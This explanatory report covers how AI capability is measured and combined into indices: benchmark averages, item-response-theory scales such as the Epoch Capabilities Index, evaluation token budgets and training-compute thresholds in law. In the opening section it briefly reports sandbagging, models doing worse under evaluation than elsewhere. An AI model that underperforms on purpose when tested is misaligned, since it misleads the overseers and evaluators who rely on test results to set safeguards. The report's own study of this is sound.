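# Composite indices of AI capability, and whether governance should follow estimates or beliefs

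## What do capability, an index of it and a belief about it mean?

An index of AI capability is a single number for how much an AI model can do, or how much its developer or a country can do with AI. Governments and companies use such numbers when they decide which models need extra safeguards, which chips a rival country may buy, or how much to spend on keeping up. They also act on what ministers, generals and executives believe about AI after getting a briefing, reading a headline or using a chatbot, and these beliefs often differ from the index.

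People who measure AI capability borrow from psychology and political science, and face the same disputes. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to know whether a test measures the trait its makers intend, a property called construct validity. Political scientists have scored countries, for instance with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's shares of six material resources.

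### Ability, estimate and belief

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The natural way to find out is to show him some genuine and fake vases and count his correct verdicts. Kevin's capability is how well he could judge all the vases he might ever meet, given decent light and a reason to try. His score on the test vases is an estimate of that capability. If an auction house hires him because he talks well about glazes, it has a belief about his capability that it may have formed without seeing his score.

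A capability, an index of it and a belief about it can all differ. Harding and Sharadin point out that if only Yuan dynasty vases are available, a high score on them is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds resemble each other.

Actual capability is what a system, a developer or a country could do under stated conditions. Nobody observes all of it, because that would require testing every task under every condition. Estimated capability is a figure derived from data by a stated method. Perceived capability is what a decision maker believes actual capability to be, and outsiders have to infer it from what that person says or does. The inference is rough because a general who wants a larger budget, for example, has reason to exaggerate the enemy's capability.

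The words "under stated conditions" matter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines capabilities by what something can do, and how competently, in specific conditions. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They use quotation marks to avoid assuming that models are agents. On their account, a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test gave it no proper chance. Experimenters have also found models that do worse under evaluation than in other settings, which is called sandbagging.

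The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for hacking skill, among other things. It expresses that skill as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a human would need, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. Each test run stops when the model has used up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, an AISI briefing from July 2026, reports that one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million.

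Both figures come from the same model. Its capability is better described by a curve than by a single number, and each figure estimates one point on that curve. If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the last score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A minister whose briefing note gives only the 40-minute figure may conclude that the model is good only for small jobs. The minister will act on that belief, which is the model's perceived capability.

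### Whose capability?

Capability can belong to a model, a developer or a country, and people discussing who is "ahead" easily switch between them. Even "the model" is ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that wraps several models in a chat interface with web access and filters. Harding and Sharadin count only the mathematical function at the core as the model, and treat everything around it, including the hidden instructions and the rule for picking the next word, as background conditions. A published score therefore always belongs to a model in a particular setup, and the same model may do more in a better one.

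Leading AI companies run internal systems that are more capable than anything the public can use, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a ranking of released models can understate what a company can already do. A company's capability also depends on how many copies of a model its chips can run at once and on whether its staff know how to build the next one, neither of which can be measured by testing a single model.

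A country's capability also includes all its developers, its data centres and electricity, and how far its firms and offices put AI to work. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Two countries with access to the same chatbot can therefore get very different amounts out of it. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, the model's score also bears on the capability of every foreign government with the chips to run it. We also cannot infer the quality of a country's models from its overall capability, since a country with a huge stock of chips may have no outstanding model.

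### Proxies, benchmarks, compute and indices

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what one wants to know. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, gives the example of a fitness tracker, which replaces the many-sided goal of health with a step count. The wearer gets a clear score but may stop thinking about health.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. It is more systematic than forming an impression by chatting with a model. But Kearns (2026) complains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report a model's score as if it were the model's ability, even though rewording the questions can change the score drastically and the model may have seen the answers during training.

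Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer can work out the figure before the model exists. Some laws therefore set compute thresholds, above which extra duties apply. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

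A composite index is one number that combines several measurements under a fixed rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, places models and benchmarks on a common scale. In their 2008 handbook on building such indices, the OECD and the European Commission recommend them for concepts that no single indicator can capture, but concede that building one depends more on the modeller's craftsmanship than on universally accepted rules.

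### Inputs, outputs and effects

People also measure capability at different stages. Inputs are the chips, money and people that go into AI development. Outputs, as used here, are test scores. Effects are what gets done in the world with AI, such as software shipped, patients treated or networks broken into.

Inputs are the easiest to count but the furthest from the goal. Kitchen's example is military spending, which rises with cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement, though none of these adds fighting strength. Current spending also leaves out equipment that a country bought years ago. An AI budget has the same weakness, because the total doesn't show whether the money bought a well-run training project or a botched one.

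Test scores come closer, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between scores and behaviour in use. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

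For many purposes, it makes sense to measure a model's effects, but these depend on much besides capability. A mediocre model may have a large effect if everybody uses it, and a hospital that forbids an excellent model will see no effect from it. Effects also come last, which is a problem for anyone who has to decide about a model before its release.

### An index is also an estimate

An index of capability depends on choices about what to count and how much, though people tend to treat it as fact, and a belief about capability as opinion, because the index comes from a formula. Suppose one model scores 90 in coding and 50 in biology, and another scores 60 and 75. If the two subjects count equally, the first model leads by 70 to 67.5. If biology counts double, the second leads by 70 to about 63. Both rules are fixed and public, and neither is a mistake. A government worried about biological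 weapons would have good reason to prefer the second rule, and a software company the first.

A figure can also change when the thing it measures has not. Kitchen recalls that Nigeria's GDP grew by 89% overnight in 2014, when statisticians updated the basis of the calculation; under many formulas for national power, the country's score would have almost doubled. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's ECI value can shift slightly when new results for other models come in.

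Estimates of the rate of progress are no firmer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI has since found that, for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when each task gets 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Part of the apparent speed of progress therefore comes from the token budget testers choose.

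### When an index and a belief disagree

Suppose an index puts a model's time horizon at 4 hours and a minister believes it is 1 hour. Write *A* for the actual figure under the conditions in question, *E* for the estimate and *B* for the belief. Then

|*E* − *B*| ≤ |*E* − *A*| + |*B* − *A*|

In words, the two errors must add up to at least the gap, which here is 3 hours. The inequality doesn't determine how much of the error belongs to each. If the true figure is 4 hours, the index is right and the minister is wrong, while if it is 1 hour, the minister is right and the index is wrong. If it is 14 hours, both are far too low, the index by 10 hours and the minister by 13. Agreement between them doesn't show that either is right, since a minister who has simply read the index will match it, errors included.

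Experiments on programmers by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, give a reason not to favour either measurements or beliefs by habit. They concern AI's effect on working speed rather than its capability, but the same reasoning applies. In the first half of 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers forecast that AI would make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The recorded times were 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On that evidence the developers' belief was wrong, but this result alone does not justify always trusting measurements over beliefs.

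The follow-up weakens this rule. From August 2025, METR ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning participants took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both intervals included zero. METR (2026) called the data an unreliable signal. More developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged them. Of those surveyed, 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The experiment was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger than it measured. By early 2026, a developer who felt much faster may have been closer to the truth than the experiment was, although METR still warns against taking such self-reports at face value.

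Working out how much of the error lies in an index and how much in a belief requires a third source, derived from neither. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes this as criterion validity, meaning whether a score correlates with an external criterion such as performance in real deployment. A later test with a larger token budget can serve as the third source. For example, AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded only failures, and only longer runs could show that some of them were due to the budget.

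Later tests can also mislead if the model has changed since the earlier ones. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It cautioned that the model was not necessarily weak at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. The next month AISI reported success in 3 of 10 attempts, but the successful runs used a newer version of the model, so they do not show what the April version could do.

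Real events need to be interpreted with the same care. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, but as Kitchen remarks, few people would conclude that it was the less powerful side. The outcome of a war depends on will and circumstance as well as strength, much as the success of a cyberattack depends partly on the target's defences.

Good third sources also tend to arrive after the export licence or the defence budget has been signed. Until one arrives, a decision maker has an index and a belief, and needs to know when the two differ and which to use for a given decision.

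## How are benchmark scores combined into one number for an AI model?

An index of AI capability starts from a table of test results, with models in the rows, benchmarks in the columns and a score in some of the cells. The easiest way to get one number per model is to average each row, which works as long as every model took the same tests and none of the tests has become too easy. When either condition fails, some index makers use item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

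### The weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a widely quoted average called the Intelligence Index. As of November 2026, its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for a quarter of the index. The coding category consists of FrontierCode 2.0, where a model changes code in open-source projects (15% of the index), and Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it does tasks through a computer's command line (10%). Raschka's (2026) gallery of model designs lists Mistral Large 4 with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. These scores average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

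The main advantage of an average is that anyone who prefers other weights can easily recalculate it. But Artificial Analysis makes some choices before averaging. In AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 knowledge questions, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate for another 5%, so a model scores higher by declining to answer than by giving a wrong answer. Another 15% comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of business projects graded partly by AI judges that pick the better of two submissions. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the difference between two ratings represents the odds of winning. It then computes (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1000 becomes 0.25 and adds 3.75 points to the index, and every further 100 rating points add 0.75. Dividing by 1000 instead would double the effect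 of the same rating differences on the index, while the official weight would still be 15%.

Averages understate the differences between the best models when some benchmarks saturate, meaning that those models all score close to the maximum. Suppose two models score 96% and 97% on an old test, and 20% and 40% on a new one. With equal weights, their averages are 58 and 68.5, a gap about half as large as on the new test alone. Artificial Analysis (2026) deals with this by replacing tests, and dropped IFBench in June because it had saturated. None of the nine evaluations in the June version remained unchanged in November, and GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in June at 20%, had been removed entirely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

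New tests keep the index useful for comparing current models, but they make scores from different versions impossible to compare directly. When version 4.0 came out in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as VentureBeat reported, although no model had become worse. Older models also drop out unless somebody tests them again. On 2 November 2026, shortly after the switch to version 5.0, Raschka found new totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis. Averaging whatever test scores each model has would not solve this, because a weak model that took only easy tests would beat a strong one that took only hard tests.

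### Estimating capability and difficulty together

IRT gets round this by estimating how hard each test is at the same time as how able each test-taker is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI, with models as the students and whole benchmarks in place of exam questions. Their framework became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on one formula:

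expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *a* the benchmark's slope. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. As *C* rises, the score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100%, and a larger *a* makes the curve steeper. The slope reflects how much the tasks within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so the score rises quickly over a narrow range of *C*. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the score rise more gradually.

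This formula makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1. Model P took only the easy one and scored 50%. Model Q scored 90% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. Model R took only the hard one and scored 60%. Solving the formula for *C* − *D* gives ln(score / (1 − score)) / *a*. P's capability therefore equals the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and Q's is 22 points higher. Q is 8.5 points below the difficulty of the hard benchmark, which is therefore 30.5 points above P. R is 4 points above the hard benchmark, so it is about 34.5 points more capable than P. P and R can be compared only because Q took both benchmarks, so an index of this kind needs many models that have taken both old and new tests.

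Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the models' capabilities. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The calculation used no information about release dates or training compute. Even so, the estimated capability of the leading models rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, and the ranking looked much as users of the models would expect. These results are some evidence that the formula measures something real.

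### From the formula to an ECI score

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model now qualifies for the published index if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A score near either end shows only that the test was far too hard or far too easy for the model. The index uses all of a qualifying model's scores, including the extreme ones.

Epoch AI then fits the formula using Bayesian statistics. The fit estimates how plausible many possible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are given the scores, rather than picking a single best set. It starts by treating all capability and difficulty values within a very wide range as equally likely. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and allows for less noise near 0% and 100% than in the middle. This produces a distribution of plausible capabilities for each model. The average is the model's ECI score, and the range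 from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the 90% interval.

The formula alone does not fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no intervals because Epoch AI chose them, not because anyone knows the models' capabilities exactly. Every other model's interval reflects uncertainty about its position relative to these two. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong or that a model saw the benchmark answers in training.

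Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last row of the table shows the formula's result for a score of 174, about the level of the strongest models in late 2026.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
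|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | about 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply, but only within a narrow band of ECI scores. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. Near each benchmark's difficulty level, a lead of 5 ECI points adds about 26 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 10 on WeirdML. Between ECI 174 and 179, the same lead adds less than 0.2 percentage points on ARC-AGI and just under 3 on WeirdML. Noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly. On ARC-AGI, it falls to about a tenth of its level in the middle of the curve, while the effect of a 5-point lead falls to less than a hundredth. Testers therefore need harder benchmarks to place the newest models with any precision.

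Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them and the steep part of the curve relating capability to score is not yet visible.

### Are older ECI scores on the same scale?

Epoch AI has changed its method since it launched the index, so a score quoted in 2025 may not match one quoted now. In an older table it published, calculated from 1,123 evaluations of 147 models, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as they are today. But Epoch AI then scored every reasoning setting separately, and the 150 belonged to GPT-5 at medium effort. GPT-5 at high effort got 149.63, although it did better on both benchmarks listed for it, with 91% against 87% on a mathematics test and 27% against 25% on a harder one. Today each model gets one value, calculated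 from its best score on each benchmark.

The method for calculating the intervals also changed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, cites Epoch AI's documentation as of 30 August 2026 and describes them as bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the index many times on resampled data. The Bayesian version therefore seems to have been introduced after that date.

Old and new scores thus share a zero point and a unit, but only the two anchor models are certain to keep the same scores. The further a model is from the anchors, the more a change of method can move its score. Suppose a new fit, before rescaling, shortened the distance between the anchors by 5% and left every other model's distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged. A model at 174 would then rise to about 176. A difference of a point or two between an old score and a new one therefore isn't evidence of progress unless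 both come from the same fit.

### Single tasks and human votes

CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, uses a simpler variant of IRT. In the evaluation published by CAISI (2026) in May, which covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, each single task has a difficulty of its own and there are no slopes:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*C* − *d*)))

where *d* is the difficulty of that task. Slopes matter less here because the spread of difficulties within a benchmark shows up directly in the values of *d*. The price is an assumption that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well, so a badly worded task counts as much as a good one. CAISI says it chose this version for its simplicity and because it predicted results well. The method also needs a record of which tasks each model solved, whereas the ECI can use a bare percentage from a developer's report. CAISI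 ran its tests itself, with fixed token budgets and the same supporting software for every model.

On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. The 261-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds are a little over four times as high. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 81% of the time.

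CAISI gives equal weight to five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within each, to every benchmark. The ECI doesn't fix weights this way, and benchmarks that separate the models better have more influence on it. Weighting domains equally stops one with many benchmarks from dominating the result, but a domain also keeps its weight after its tests have become easy. For example, all four models in CAISI's main comparison scored at least 90% on its three mathematics competitions.

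Arena, which used to be called LMArena, does without a fixed set of questions. Visitors to its website type in whatever they like, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The standard way of turning such votes into ratings is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

with *b* for each model's strength. This is CAISI's curve again, with an opponent in place of a task. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, who use Bradley–Terry to study which tasks models prefer, multiply the strengths by 400 / ln 10 to put them on the Elo scale. There, too, 400 points are a tenfold difference in odds, and a lead of 600 means winning about 97% of the time.

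Although the formulas match, an Arena rating measures which replies voters prefer, whereas benchmark answers are scored against a correct answer or a marking scheme. Voters can prefer a fluent, well-laid-out answer that is wrong, though one version of the rating adjusts for style. An advantage of Arena is that a question a visitor has just made up cannot have leaked into the training data. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results out of the ECI because the ECI formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

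### Is one dimension enough?

All these methods assume that models can be placed on a single scale from weak to strong. Ho and colleagues admit that this is "of course not the case" and say they made the assumption for simplicity. They tested how well it worked by predicting each benchmark score from the model's single capability number. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40.

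The remaining differences between predicted and actual scores are partly systematic. On SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Epoch AI has since described benchmark scores as general capability plus a second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness".

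Humans fit on the line even less well. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse pattern. In the ECI formula, a test-taker who scores above 50% on one benchmark and below 50% on another has a capability between the two benchmarks' difficulties. Fitting the humans' results therefore requires GPQA to be harder than ARC-AGI, but fitting the models' results requires it to be easier, and no choice of slopes can satisfy both.

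In 2026 researchers extended the ECI to measure four abilities per test-taker: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) and "legacy" question answering. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This version predicted scores held back from the fit far better than a single number did. But the researchers had results for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The sets matched only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. Even then, the human groups' agentic scores differed in four of the ten runs.

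Zhu built a separate capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores, but also had too little data to establish whether capability has one dimension or several. For a stricter check, Zhu used results on individual questions, which were available for five benchmarks, to estimate each model's ability on one benchmark at a time, and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking on the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.728, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For chess puzzles it was 0.098, so a model's general capability barely predicted how well it did on them.

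The evidence against a strictly one-dimensional scale is strong, but nobody has shown which dimensions should replace it. A single scale is still adequate for tracking AI progress over several years, because most abilities have improved together, and by much more than contemporary models differ from one another. It can mislead anyone interested in one particular skill. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even though it is very capable in its own field.

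Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect of a model with a general score of 160. To receive a score for a field, a model must score between 5% and 95% on at least two of that field's benchmarks. The mathematics and software indices reuse benchmarks from the general index, but the cybersecurity index also includes many that the general index leaves out. A government worried about hacking would learn more from the cybersecurity score than from the general one.

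### Which tests, and who has seen them

The choice of benchmarks implicitly weights the combined score. If most of the benchmarks with a long enough history test programming and mathematics, the "general" trend mainly reflects those two fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges this problem. It found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

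Developers also have an interest in which benchmarks are used, and they can report only the tests on which their model does well. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about level with models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but it performed like a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's suite, which was fixed in advance. Epoch AI reduces the problem by running some tests itself and by taking results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. Developers still supplied 26% of the scores in Zhu's data, which come from Epoch AI's collection, and 40% of those on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones.

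Contamination, meaning that a model saw test questions during training, is harder to correct for. A contaminated model looks more capable than it is, and IRT alone cannot separate contamination from real capability. Keeping test questions private helps prevent this. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of evaluations with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45% in September 2026, according to a post archived by The Code, a newsletter. Epoch AI points to some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tailor them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the ECI understates closed models' lead.

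How much contamination distorts an index depends on what the index is used for. Zhu needed a capability scale to measure how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality. Nine of the ten linking benchmarks could be tested for irregularities. On six of those nine, models from different years scored differently from what their overall capability predicted. This could be because newer models had seen the questions, though Zhu notes that the years also differ in other ways.

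When Zhu removed these six and fitted the scale again, the ranking of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models did change. Treating the capability estimates as exact, Zhu found that prices fell by about 59% a year on the original scale and only about 32% on the new one. The difference was smaller under Zhu's main method, which Zhu chose before seeing the results and which allows for uncertainty in the estimates. That smaller difference could be due to chance.

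The case for distrusting distances between models' scores is therefore weaker than the most striking figures suggest, but distances are clearly more fragile than rankings. The claim that model A is ahead of model B may still hold after six doubtful benchmarks are removed, even if the claim that A's lead has doubled since last year does not. Any claim that a rival is a certain number of months behind also depends on distances.

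### What a point means

Epoch AI says that a step of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale. Under the formula, equal steps multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, whether a model starts at 100 or at 140. Equal steps may not bring equal gains in economic value or in danger. Percentage differences between scores are meaningless, because Epoch AI could just as well have set the scale's anchors at 30 and 50. A model with 165 is therefore not 10% more capable than one with 150.

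Some researchers convert the scale into units that people can picture. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons, a measure of the same kind as AISI's. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When the ECI was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Any flaws in the time horizons carry over to this conversion, which also may not hold for models more capable than those it was fitted to.

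The indices agree with one another fairly well. Wang and colleagues compared the Intelligence Index with six other measures across 20 models, or fewer where scores were missing. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 with the Arena rating to 0.97 with both Artificial Analysis's own Coding Index and GPQA Diamond, a selection of the GPQA questions. Zhu's scale had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models.

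These figures are less reassuring than they look. The Intelligence Index included GPQA Diamond until September 2026 and also includes coding tests, so the highest correlations are partly between the index and its own components. The model's release date, one of the six other measures, also had a correlation of at least 0.75. As Zhu remarks about similar checks, almost any sensible measure will rank models in roughly the right order when newer models are generally better. If the same contamination affects all the benchmarks, the indices will match each other but share the same error.

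The 20 models also had widely spread scores, from 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to 57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Decisions usually depend on much smaller differences. A correlation across that 45-point range can't show whether GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is more capable.

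## How well does training compute stand in for capability, and why do laws use it?

A model can't be scored on an index of test results until it is finished. Developers can estimate its training compute, counted in FLOP, months sooner, because it determines how many chips they must book and for how long. Largely for this reason, the EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models fall under extra rules, although even its defenders call it a crude proxy for capability.

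### Counting the operations

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. For every token of training text, the model multiplies and adds once per parameter, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more. So, roughly,

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

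Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares this with a more detailed calculation that allows for the extra work of processing long texts. The detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%.

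Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, the middle of the usual range, they would need about 67 days for 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that large training runs tend to last. Across 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size rarely matters when the legal thresholds are powers of ten, unless a model's compute is close to a threshold.

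In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count toward training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. With about 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much, and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

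Experts disagree more about which compute to include. A recital in the EU's AI Act lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Erben and colleagues would leave out compute used to generate synthetic data that could just as well train other models. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on general text. It is also unclear how to count compute for combined models. If a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, the total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, but admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

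### What compute tracks and what it misses

More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting the next token falls in a regular way as compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws. Models that predict text better also tend to do better at useful tasks. Developers have acted on this by using more compute. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

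Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation has exceptions. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones until developers scaled them up further. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute predicts average performance over many tasks only weakly and is unreliable for any single task. A government will therefore learn little from a model's FLOP count about whether the model can hack into a power company.

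Part of the problem is that developers now get a lot of capability from small amounts of additional training. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, yet they cite research in which improvements made after pre-training were worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked, takes a larger share. DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pre-training. If the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 make up the other 80%, R1 took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total. That is less than half the EU threshold, yet R1 seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months.

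Training compute can rank even one company's models in the wrong order. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on scaling up the later stages of training.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The student's total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher, though without the teacher the student would have needed more compute to reach that level.

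Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers. When AISI gave one model more tokens per task, its time horizon rose about sixfold, even though its training compute hadn't changed.

### Effective compute

Researchers try to account for better methods by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods become three times as efficient every year, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 / 3², or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, two years later. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP at that point has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is how much the old methods would have needed to match it.

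Three is within the range of two to six that Bengio and colleagues cite from a 2024 study, but recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho and colleagues estimated about six, with a range from one, meaning no progress, to 50. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of ten for all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed two years later for what once took 10^25 |
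|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 × 10^23 |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 4 × 10^21 |

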